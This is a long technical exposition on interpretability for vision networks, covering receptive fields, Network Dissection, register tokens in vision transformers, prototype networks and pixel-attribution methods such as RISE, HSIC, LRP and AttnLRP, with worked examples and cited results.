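A kernel of width $k$ covers $k - 1$ positions beyond the first, and each adds $j$ pixels to the region's width $r$. AlexNet's first layer has a kernel of 11 and a stride of 4, so $r$ = 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 and $j$ becomes 4. The next layer is a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The same calculation applies, and its window of 3 gives $r$ = 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. The table continues to the end of the convolutional layers.

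| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Spacing of positions after it (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 195 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve the recursion in one line:

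$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

At conv5, neighbouring positions on the activation map correspond to points 16 pixels apart in the image, but each position takes input from a square 163 pixels wide. That square has about 100 times the area of a square 16 pixels wide and covers just over half of the image.

Araujo and colleagues also show where each receptive field is centred, which affects how the activation map should be enlarged. Convolutional layers usually pad the edges of their input with zeros, which shifts the fields. For conv5, the field at position $u$ along one axis, counted from 0, is centred on pixel 17 + 16$u$. The first field runs from pixel −64 to pixel 98, so part of it lies outside the photograph. Stretching the 13 cells evenly across the image would put the first centre at about pixel 8 instead of 17. That nine-pixel error could move the highlight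 from a bird's eye to its beak, though it hardly matters for a large object such as a horse.

In newer convolutional networks, the theoretical receptive field hardly narrows down which part of the image could have influenced an activation. Many of these networks have several paths from input to output, and the path with the largest receptive field sets the size for the whole network. By the last layer, the field is 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50 and 3,039 in Inception-ResNet-v2, so any pixel in a typical 224-pixel photograph could have influenced any activation in that layer.

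### Why the effective receptive field is smaller

Pixels at the edge of a receptive field usually have much less influence than those in the middle. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting paths. In a one-dimensional network with three layers, kernels of width 3 and all weights equal to 1, seven pixels can reach a given output. From left to right, they have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to it. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths to the output and a corner pixel has one.

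As layers accumulate, the counts approach a bell curve, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. For $n$ layers with equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

With 20 layers and kernels of width 3, σ is about 3.7 pixels. Almost all the influence falls within two standard deviations of the centre, a span of about 15 pixels, whereas the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. With 80 layers, the theoretical field grows to 161 pixels, but the span only doubles, to about 29. The effective receptive field, the region with non-negligible influence, therefore grows with the square root of depth and takes up a shrinking share of the theoretical field.

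This derivation assumes a network without ReLU. In experiments on artificial networks, Luo and colleagues found that the influence was nearly bell-shaped with ReLU too, and that the effective field grew roughly as the square root of depth.

Training can enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label every part of street scenes. The theoretical field of its top layer was 505 pixels across. The effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 after it, which is still less than a tenth of the theoretical area.

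These results help justify reading a region off the map, because the pixels near the centre of the field usually matter most. But Luo and colleagues measured influence by the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which describes only the effect of small changes to that pixel. Their results also describe typical influence across inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know about one feature in one photograph.

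### Measuring the field with a sliding patch

A more direct test is to cover part of the photograph and see whether the activation changes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) with two copies of AlexNet, one trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and the other to recognise places such as bedrooms and bookstores.

"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" selected the images that activated each neuron most from a set of 200,000. It covered an 11 by 11 pixel square of each image with random pixels, recorded how much the activation changed, and repeated this across the image in steps of three pixels. This took about 5,000 altered copies per image and produced a map of how much each location mattered. It then shifted each neuron's maps to put the point of strongest activation in the middle, and averaged them over the top images.

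The result is an empirical receptive field. In the places network, it was 17.8 pixels wide at pool1, where the theoretical width is 19. The gap grew with depth, with empirical and theoretical widths of 37.4 and 67 pixels at pool2, 60.0 and 131 at conv4, and 72.0 and 195 at pool5. At pool5, the empirical field covered only about 14% of the theoretical area. The object network had almost the same widths.

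However, a small patch can miss pixels that matter. If a face feature needs only one visible eye, covering one eye at a time barely changes the activation, so the test wrongly suggests that eyes are irrelevant. Averaging also hides variation between photographs. An auditor with one puzzling image should look at the map for that image and try larger patches.

Zhou and colleagues (2014) used the measured fields to cut out the active region of each neuron's top images. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, what the regions had in common. For each neuron, the workers named a theme for 60 of these cropped images and marked any that did not fit. In every layer, about 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images. The method was slow because a person had to look at every neuron.

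### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses a labelled dataset instead of a person to identify what a neuron responds to. The dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and has labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. People had already outlined most of these concepts pixel by pixel, though texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. The method checks whether a neuron's active region matches any of the outlines.

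First, it runs every Broden image through the network and finds the threshold $T_k$ that neuron $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges each activation map, taking care to place each value at the centre of its receptive field, and keeps the pixels at or above $T_k$. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the match between them is the intersection over union (IoU):

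$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a horse covers 6,000 pixels of a photograph and the neuron's mask covers 2,000, of which 1,500 are on the horse. The union is 6,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 = 6,500 pixels, so this image alone would give a score of 1,500 ÷ 6,500 = 0.23. The intersections and unions are summed over the whole dataset, so mistakes in other images lower the score. If a second photograph has a horse of 5,000 pixels but no active pixels, and a third has no horse but 1,000 active pixels on a dog, the score falls to 1,500 ÷ 12,500 = 0.12.

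A neuron counts as a detector if its best IoU with any concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after that concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cutoff as surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30.

A low intersection-over-union score can still reflect a real association between a neuron and a concept. Suppose horses cover 5% of all pixels and a neuron's mask covers 0.5%. The score would be only 0.10 if the whole mask lay on horses, and about 0.005 if the mask were scattered at random. A neuron that just reaches the 0.04 threshold for the label "horse" has about 42% of its mask on horses, compared with 5% by chance. However, more than half of its active region may be on something else.

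The fixed 0.5% also excludes some concepts. A label that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04, however well the neuron follows it, because the mask is too small. Sky could easily be such a label in a collection of outdoor photographs. The method can also find only concepts in Broden, so a neuron with a low score may still have a clear meaning. In the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) defend the cutoff on the grounds that changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single label.

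### Did people agree with the labels?

The journal version also has the fullest human check, on the version of AlexNet that recognises places. Three people wrote a short phrase for each neuron after looking at its top image patches. Other raters then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid, and the neurons that passed were called interpretable. For these neurons, raters saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The phrases included both human descriptions and Network Dissection labels, and the raters didn't know which were which.

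| Layer | Neurons with a valid human description | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

People found 882 of the 1,376 neurons (64%) interpretable. The automatic labels were worse than the human ones in every layer, although the gap narrowed towards the end of the network. They were particularly poor for textures. At conv5, raters approved 39% of the automatic texture labels but 96% of the human descriptions of the same neurons. For objects, they approved 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human descriptions.

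The percentages in the last two columns leave out the neurons that nobody could describe. At conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138 neurons, so only 54% of the whole layer had an automatic label that people accepted. At conv1, the same calculation gives about 22%.

A rater's approval is also a weak test of a label. Network Dissection labeled one conv4 neuron "crosswalk", while people labeled it "horizontal lines". A rater who sees only photographs of pedestrian crossings could reasonably approve either label.

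Kuwajima and colleagues ran a larger human study on conv5 of CaffeNet in 2019. They traced activations back through the layers to draw the regions, had a person name what each channel responded to, and explained each prediction by listing up to three channels. In 12,800 small tasks, 75% of workers said the explanation was consistent with the photograph, and 70% said it was consistent with the predicted label. But an explanation such as "animal legs" would be consistent with almost any photograph of a horse, whether or not the channel responded to the legs.

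Network Dissection showed that the neurons in conv5, a convolutional layer, are much more meaningful than random directions in that layer. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's 256 neurons at random, they found 80% fewer distinct concepts. If every direction were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same. The rotation lost no information. When Zhou and colleagues (2017) retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated neurons and 51.9% without rotation. Directions learned from the data may be even more meaningful than the neurons.

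These methods date from when AlexNet and its successors were the standard networks. Later naming methods replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text, but it is still common to show the pixels where the activation is above a high threshold.

### Activation maps from patch tokens

A vision transformer makes the first steps easier, because the auditor can colour each token's square of the image by the feature's value without accounting for strides and padding.

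Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built PatchSAE on this idea in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. They trained an SAE with 49,152 dictionary features on all the tokens from the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers. Multiplying each image square by the feature's value there darkens the squares where the feature is inactive and leaves the others visible. In two photographs of hens in different styles, one feature was active on the hen in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" each appeared in only one. Lim and colleagues chose these features from the ten strongest in each image because they were interpretable, so they show what the maps can look like at their best.

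The score for a whole image is the number of squares where the feature exceeds a small threshold. This favours images where the feature covers a large area. A photograph where the feature fires weakly on 60 squares ranks above one where it fires strongly on two. An auditor looking for a feature that responds to small objects, such as eyes, would do better to rank images by their single strongest square.

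The SAE may also leave holes in the map. With a TopK SAE where K is 38, a stripe feature that ranks 38th in strength at one square and 39th at the next keeps its value at the first and drops to zero at the second, even if the network's activations at the two squares are almost the same. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of fragmentation to a more general cause, which is that a standard SAE treats every patch as independent of its neighbours. Their Spatial-SAE takes the neighbours into account. It beat standard SAEs in 96% of comparisons on average on synthetic data with known concepts, and it improved interpretability on DINOv2. However, its reconstruction is less accurate, mostly in fine spatial detail.

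The larger problem is attention, which makes a token's theoretical receptive field the whole image from the first layer onwards. The activation map shows where the network stores a value, but the cause of that value may be elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found this to be true of many CLIP features.

### Register tokens: bright squares on empty background

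In some vision transformers, the tokens for a few patches of blank wall or sky hold information about the entire image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) discovered this in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* while investigating why DINOv2 was surprisingly bad at finding objects without labels, a task its predecessor DINO did well. They measured the norm, or length, of each token's vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150, and these outliers were typically about ten times as long as the rest.

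The outliers appeared on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to see what information the tokens held. The models correctly identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% for outliers. Pixel reconstructions were also less accurate from outliers, so these tokens had lost much of their local content.

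Outlier tokens were much better than ordinary tokens for identifying what the photograph showed. Given a single token, a classifier named the type of aircraft correctly 79.1% of the time from an outlier and 17.1% from an ordinary token. For cars, the figures were 85.2% and 10.8%. The gap was small on ImageNet's broader categories, at 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens as storage.

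An auditor could easily misread an activation map. If a feature for a particular model of aircraft fires on a blank patch of sky, the highlighted region suggests that the feature detects sky. The images that activate the feature most strongly would seem to confirm this, since photographs of aircraft usually contain sky.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found direct evidence that the location of an outlier has little to do with what is in the patch. In one version of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer consistently had high activations at the outliers. Copying these neurons' highest values to another patch and setting the neurons to zero everywhere else moved the outlier to that patch. The researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Moving outliers onto misleading text in an image made the text less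 likely to fool the model, which fits the finding that outliers lose their local content.

Darcet and colleagues propose giving the network somewhere else to store this information. They train it with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no part of the image. The outliers then disappear from the patches. One register is enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four. Scores for finding objects without labels on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 in DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

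Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues add one blank token to an existing model and move the outliers there. This gave attention maps as clean as those from trained registers. Deleting the outliers by setting the responsible neurons to zero everywhere cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the network depends on the information the outliers carry.

Auditors can't tell from a model's size whether it has this problem. Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found outliers in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3, an image classifier. They also found that a patch can attract unusually high attention from the [CLS] token without having a high norm, as in the large version of DINOv2.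 An auditor can find the tokens that distort an activation map by checking norms, but one who uses attention maps has to check the attention values too.

Outliers can affect the dictionary as well as the map. If 2% of tokens are ten times as long as the others, each has 100 times the squared length, and together they make up about two thirds of the total squared length. An SAE trained to minimise squared error would then use much of its capacity to reconstruct tokens that carry little information about their own patches. Rescaling all tokens to the same length before training reduces this effect, and excluding the outliers removes it.

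Registers make maps cleaner but take some information out of them. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the [CLS] token may take its information from the registers instead of the patches, which would make it harder to find the image region behind a judgment about the whole image. Some newer models rely on registers even more, such as the one described in *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which uses them to exchange information between several images. When a feature fires on a register, that activation has no image location, so an auditor should list it separately.

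### Networks that tie each feature to a training patch

All the methods so far try to find the image region for an existing feature. Another approach is to build the network so that each feature comes with a region. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, called prototypes, and it shows the user the matches.

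A prototype is a vector of the same length as the activation vector at one position of the network's last convolutional grid. For a new photograph, the network computes the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and the vector at each position, and converts it to a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of about 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. Each prototype's score is its highest similarity anywhere on the grid, and each species' score is a weighted sum of the prototype scores.

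During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest activation vector from a training image of the same species. Each prototype therefore corresponds to one position in one training photograph. To display a prototype, the method enlarges the similarity map for that photograph and draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. It does the same for the new photograph, so the user sees two boxed regions and is told that one looks like the other.

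The link between the prototype and the training photograph is exact, but the box only marks a region of an enlarged activation map. The display rule makes the box small, since 5% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image would fill a square about 50 pixels wide. In a ResNet-50, the vector behind that box can depend on every pixel in the photograph, and the box would be just as small if the match depended on the background.

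In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed that the matches can be misleading. They made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's stomach by adding noise too faint for people to notice. JPEG compression, which people barely notice, could also change the similarity scores. The noise was designed to fool the network, so the first result doesn't show how often such matches occur in ordinary photographs. The compression result is more worrying in practice because ordinary photographs vary in compression.

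In a 2024 benchmark, Sacha and colleagues tested whether the highlighted box contains everything that affects a prototype's activation. They altered the image outside the box and measured how the activation changed. The activation often depended on pixels outside the box, a problem they call spatial misalignment.

User studies suggest that people don't notice these problems. *HIVE*, a 2022 study by Kim, Meister and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants, tested ProtoPNet and a related method, ProtoTree, alongside two other kinds of explanation. Participants tended to trust predictions that came with an explanation, even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations did not help them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. For the two prototype methods, participants' ratings of how similar the paired patches looked also differed from the network's similarity scores.

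Researchers have tried several fixes. One is to trace the similarity score back to the pixels instead of enlarging the map, which shows more accurately what caused the match. Another is to show several patches for each prototype, as *This Looks Like Those* does.

Carmichael and colleagues changed the network instead. Their PixPNet (2024) limits the receptive field so that a prototype can depend only on a small part of the image, and maps each prototype back to exactly those pixels. Pixels outside that part cannot affect the match, so the location is trustworthy, but the auditor still has to work out which property of those pixels produced the match.

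## Tracing an activation back to the pixels that caused it

In a vision transformer, a feature can activate far from the part of the image that caused the activation. Han and colleagues found a feature in CLIP, which they named "Despair", that peaks on a patch of background floor in one photograph. Spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph cause the activation, not the floor, and the feature activates only when there is also a frowning face.

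Attention makes this possible. Suppose an attention step measures how strongly each token represents pills, then adds up those values, weighted by attention, and writes the sum along a different direction, "despair". The pills' token has a pill value of 10 and all the others have 0. If the floor's token gives 60% of its attention to the pills' token, it receives 0.6 × 10 = 6 units of despair. If the pills' token gives 20% of its attention to itself, it receives 2. The activation map for despair is therefore three times as bright on the floor as on the pills.

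An auditor can't undo this just by looking up the attention weights, which describe one step at a time and leave out everything the rest of the network does to the tokens. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that attention rollout, which chains together the attention maps of successive layers, produces noisy maps with checkerboard patterns.

Attribution methods trace a feature's activation back to the pixels that caused it. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain a class score, such as the score for "dog", but they work for any single number the network computes. To explain a feature, the auditor replaces the class score with the feature's value, written $z(I)$ for an image $I$ and usually taken at the token where the feature peaks. Hiding part of the image may move the peak, so the auditor should decide beforehand whether to keep measuring at the original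 token or take the maximum over all tokens.

### Occlusion

The simplest method is to cover a patch $p$ and measure how far the feature's value falls:

$$A(p) = z(I) - z(I \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

Zhou and colleagues slid a patch across images given to AlexNet, which takes one run of the network, or forward pass, for each position of the patch. For example, a patch 64 pixels wide, moved 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image, has 21 × 21 = 441 positions and so needs 441 forward passes.

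A simplified version of the Despair photograph might have four squares, showing the pills, the face, the floor and the wall. The feature activates at 8 when the pills and the face are both visible, and at 0 otherwise. Covering either of them removes the whole activation, so each scores 8, while the floor and wall score 0. These scores correctly give the effect of covering each square, but they add up to 16, so they are not shares of the activation.

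Occlusion fails when one part can stand in for another, as with the face feature that needs only one visible eye.

### RISE: many random masks

RISE avoids this problem by hiding several parts of the image at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by $N$ random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and average the masks, weighting each one by the network's output. With a feature's value as the output, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

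$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here ⊙ multiplies each image pixel by its mask value, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of a pixel that stays visible. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, the score is essentially the mean output over the masks that keep the pixel.

The four-square photograph has 16 possible masks, and the feature activates only when the pills and face are both visible. The pills are visible in 8 masks, and the face is also visible in half of those, so the pills score 4. The face scores 4 for the same reason. The floor is also visible in 8 masks, but only a quarter of those show both the pills and the face, so the floor scores 2, as does the wall. If two pill bottles replaced the pills and face, and either bottle was enough to activate the feature, each bottle would score 8 and the other squares 6.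 RISE scores the relevant squares highest in both cases, but irrelevant squares don't score zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful.

In practice, each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is on or off with equal probability. Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge the grid, smoothing the edges between cells, and shift it by a random amount. They don't mask pixels independently because slight pixel changes can alter a network's output a lot and there would be far too many possible masks to sample. Even a 7 by 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, about 560 trillion.

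RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Some maps were still noisy, with background regions highlighted by chance, especially when the objects in an image differed in size. The mask grid also limits the maps' detail, because each cell is 32 pixels wide and covers four patches in a transformer with 16-pixel patches.

The number of forward passes is less of a problem for an auditor with many features to examine, because each pass computes every feature. The same 4,000 passes can produce a map for each of the 7,680 entries in a dictionary. Colin and colleagues (2026) used RISE for the heatmaps in their human study, which covered 5,895 features with nine top images each.

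### HSIC: measuring dependence

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, also hide random sets of patches, but they get more out of each forward pass. They score a patch by how strongly the output depends on whether it is visible, using a statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For patch $i$ and $n$ masks, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{H}_i = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_i\, C\, L\, C)$$

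Each entry of $K_i$ compares two masks and is higher if both show patch $i$ or both hide it. The matching entry of $L$ is higher if the two masks led to similar outputs. Multiplying by $C$ subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. The score is large when pairs of masks that both show or both hide the patch also tend to give similar outputs.

In the four-square photograph, the feature's value is always 0 when the pills are hidden and is 8 half the time when they are visible, so the pills get a positive score. Hiding the floor doesn't change the distribution of values, so the floor scores 0, apart from sampling error. This makes HSIC maps easier to read than RISE maps. But HSIC can't be negative, so a patch that suppresses the feature looks the same as one that excites it.

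Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 forward passes on a 7 by 7 grid. With 764 passes, explaining a ResNet50 prediction took 0.96 seconds, compared with 8.43 seconds for RISE.

HSIC can also find patches that matter together. The interaction between patches $i$ and $j$ is the score for the pair minus the two separate scores:

$$\mathcal{H}_{i \times j} = \mathcal{H}_{(i,j)} - \mathcal{H}_i - \mathcal{H}_j$$

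For a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single patch, which covered the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose this photograph because it showed an interaction, and many images show none. Still, a feature like Despair needs this kind of test.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Methods that use the network's internals are usually much faster. The gradient $\partial z / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the feature's value changes with pixel value $x_i$, and a single backward pass computes it for every pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives gradient times input, the measure that Colin and colleagues applied to features instead of pixels to rank the features. Novello and colleagues timed gradient times input at 0.023 seconds per image.

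The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, so it can be misleading. Suppose a feature's value rises with the contrast $x$ of some stripes until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If the stripes have a contrast of 2, changing it slightly doesn't affect the feature's value, so the gradient is zero and the stripes appear irrelevant.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

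$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the stripe example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in contrast gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the feature's full value. In general, the scores add up to the feature's value on the image minus its value on the baseline.

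The method needs a backward pass at each step along the path, and it took about 45 times as long as gradient times input. Its results also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so if a feature responds to a bird's black eye, the method gives the eye's pixels no credit. Achtibat and colleagues found that averaging doesn't remove enough of the gradient noise in large transformers.

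### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits the feature's value among the numbers that produced it, one layer at a time. It starts with the feature's value as the total relevance. At each layer, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it back to its inputs $x_i$ in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{h_j + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

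The weight $w_{ji}$ connects input $i$ to neuron $j$, $h_j$ is the neuron's total before the ReLU, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron received 6 from one input and 2 from another and has a relevance of 4, the inputs get relevances of 3 and 1. A ReLU passes its relevance back unchanged. The total relevance stays the same at each layer, apart from what the neurons' constant offsets absorb, so the pixel scores add up to roughly the value being explained.

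This ε-rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives contributions of +100 and −99 and has a relevance of 1, its inputs get relevances of 100 and −99, and the next layer may enlarge them again. The γ-rule reduces this instability by giving positive contributions extra weight. With γ = 1 and positive inputs, the contributions count as +200 and −99, so the relevances are about 1.98 and −0.98.

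That makes the map cleaner, but it also shows a weakness of LRP, since the result depends on rules someone chose. Occlusion measures what happens when a patch is hidden, but a relevance score has no such direct meaning, so it needs to be checked against actual changes to the image.

### CRP: one channel at a time

Ordinary LRP starts from a class score and mixes everything the network used into one heatmap. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) separates the parts by letting relevance through only one channel of a chosen layer. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes this as a filter added to the LRP formula. For a chosen channel $c$,

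$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{h_j + \epsilon}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. Below that layer, relevance spreads as usual.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* applies this to a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap is brightest on the head. The maps for individual channels show a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head, two "dots" channels on the torso, and a channel for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The red-spot channel is also the second most relevant one at the tail, where the bird has a red stripe. The scores in each map add up to that channel's contribution to the prediction, and the dotted texture contributes most. The maps show locations but don't prove that the channel names are right,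 because the researchers chose the names by interpreting example images.

A CRP map that starts from the class "dog" shows which pixels contributed to the dog score through a fur channel. If the photograph also contains a fur coat that activates the channel but doesn't affect the dog score, the map may omit the coat. An auditor who wants to know why the channel fired at all needs to start the relevance calculation at the channel itself.

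### AttnLRP: rules for transformers

The ε-rule assumes that a layer adds up weighted inputs, and attention doesn't work like that. It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image: the attention weights and the values they collect. AttnLRP gives each of them half the relevance. For an output number $O = \sum_i a_i v_i$ with relevance $R$, the attention weight $a_i$ and the value $v_i$ each receive

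$$\frac{a_i v_i}{2\,O}\, R$$

In the earlier example, the floor's token received 0.6 × 10 = 6 units of despair. Relevance is split equally, with 3 units going back to the pills' value and 3 to the attention weight. The attention weight's share then goes back to whatever made the floor's token attend to the pills, which may include the floor.

A softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Even if every score is zero, each of 197 tokens gets a weight of 1/197, so part of every weight comes from no particular input. AttnLRP drops that part of the relevance instead of assigning it to the tokens. In layers that rescale a token's numbers, the ordinary derivation would lose about 99% of the relevance, so AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance straight through.

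To test the method, Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of ImageNet photographs, starting with the parts each map ranked highest, and recorded how ViT-B/16's class score fell. They then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked parts. With a good map, the score drops quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they measured faithfulness by the area between the two score curves.

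| Method | Faithfulness on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Earlier LRP for transformers, ε-rule | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP (fits a linear model to masked images) | 4.71 |
| Earlier LRP for transformers, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |

Most of the gain on this network comes from the γ-rule, which raised the earlier method's score from 2.53 to 6.06. The new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that tuning γ remains crucial for vision transformers, so an auditor who uses a default value on a new network may get a much worse map.

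AttnLRP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass per map, so it takes less compute than RISE to follow one feature through many photographs. RISE can take less compute when there are thousands of features to map in a single photograph.

### How often do activation maps mislead?

Han and colleagues' procedure, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), starts from a dictionary feature's value at the token where it is highest. It propagates relevance back through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer, normally with AttnLRP. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field. The map is specific to one feature in one photograph, unlike the effective receptive field that Luo and colleagues measured.

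The test of CaFE used CLIP ViT-L/14, with a Matryoshka SAE trained for each layer on 500 million image patches from ImageNet. It started from a blank image, added patches of the original photograph in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. The patches were ranked either by CaFE or by the activation map, with the highest activations first.

CaFE's order recovered the activation much faster across the layers. AttnLRP did better than KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients. Recovery improved modestly even for features whose activation maps already looked sensible. Han and colleagues report these results as curves without summary numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with other work.

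They then looked at the first 100 features in each layer and flagged as "non-local" any whose brightest patches did not match the attribution map. Before layer 9, non-local features were rare, and all of them fired only on the [CLS] token, which has no position in the image. Non-local features became more common in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour" and "three". A "roaring face" feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

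The 14% is a rough estimate. With 100 features, sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 22%. If the features are numbered in the Matryoshka SAE's order, the first 100 may also be atypical, because the earliest ones tend to represent broader concepts. Han and colleagues judged the features by hand and acknowledge that this is subjective. They also assume the attribution map is correct, so a faulty map would make an ordinary feature look non-local.

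Storage tokens, which Darcet and colleagues found on blank backgrounds in OpenCLIP, could also explain some cases. The patch of floor where Despair peaks could be one of these tokens, and checking the length of its vector would help settle this.

Even so, an error rate of around one in seven matters to someone describing thousands of features, and the errors may not be obvious. A despair feature that peaks on a floor looks odd because floors have nothing to do with despair, but a boat feature that wrongly peaked on water would look reasonable.

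### Insertion and deletion tests

The insertion test works for a map from any source. Its counterpart, the deletion test, starts with the full photograph and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. In both tests, the feature's value is plotted against the share of pixels inserted or removed, and the score is the area under the curve. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

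The four-square Despair photograph shows why an auditor needs both. The table gives the scores of three rankings as fractions of the feature's full value.

| Ranking, most important first | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pills, face, floor, wall | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Floor, wall, pills, face | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Pills, floor, wall, face | 0.125 | 0.125 |

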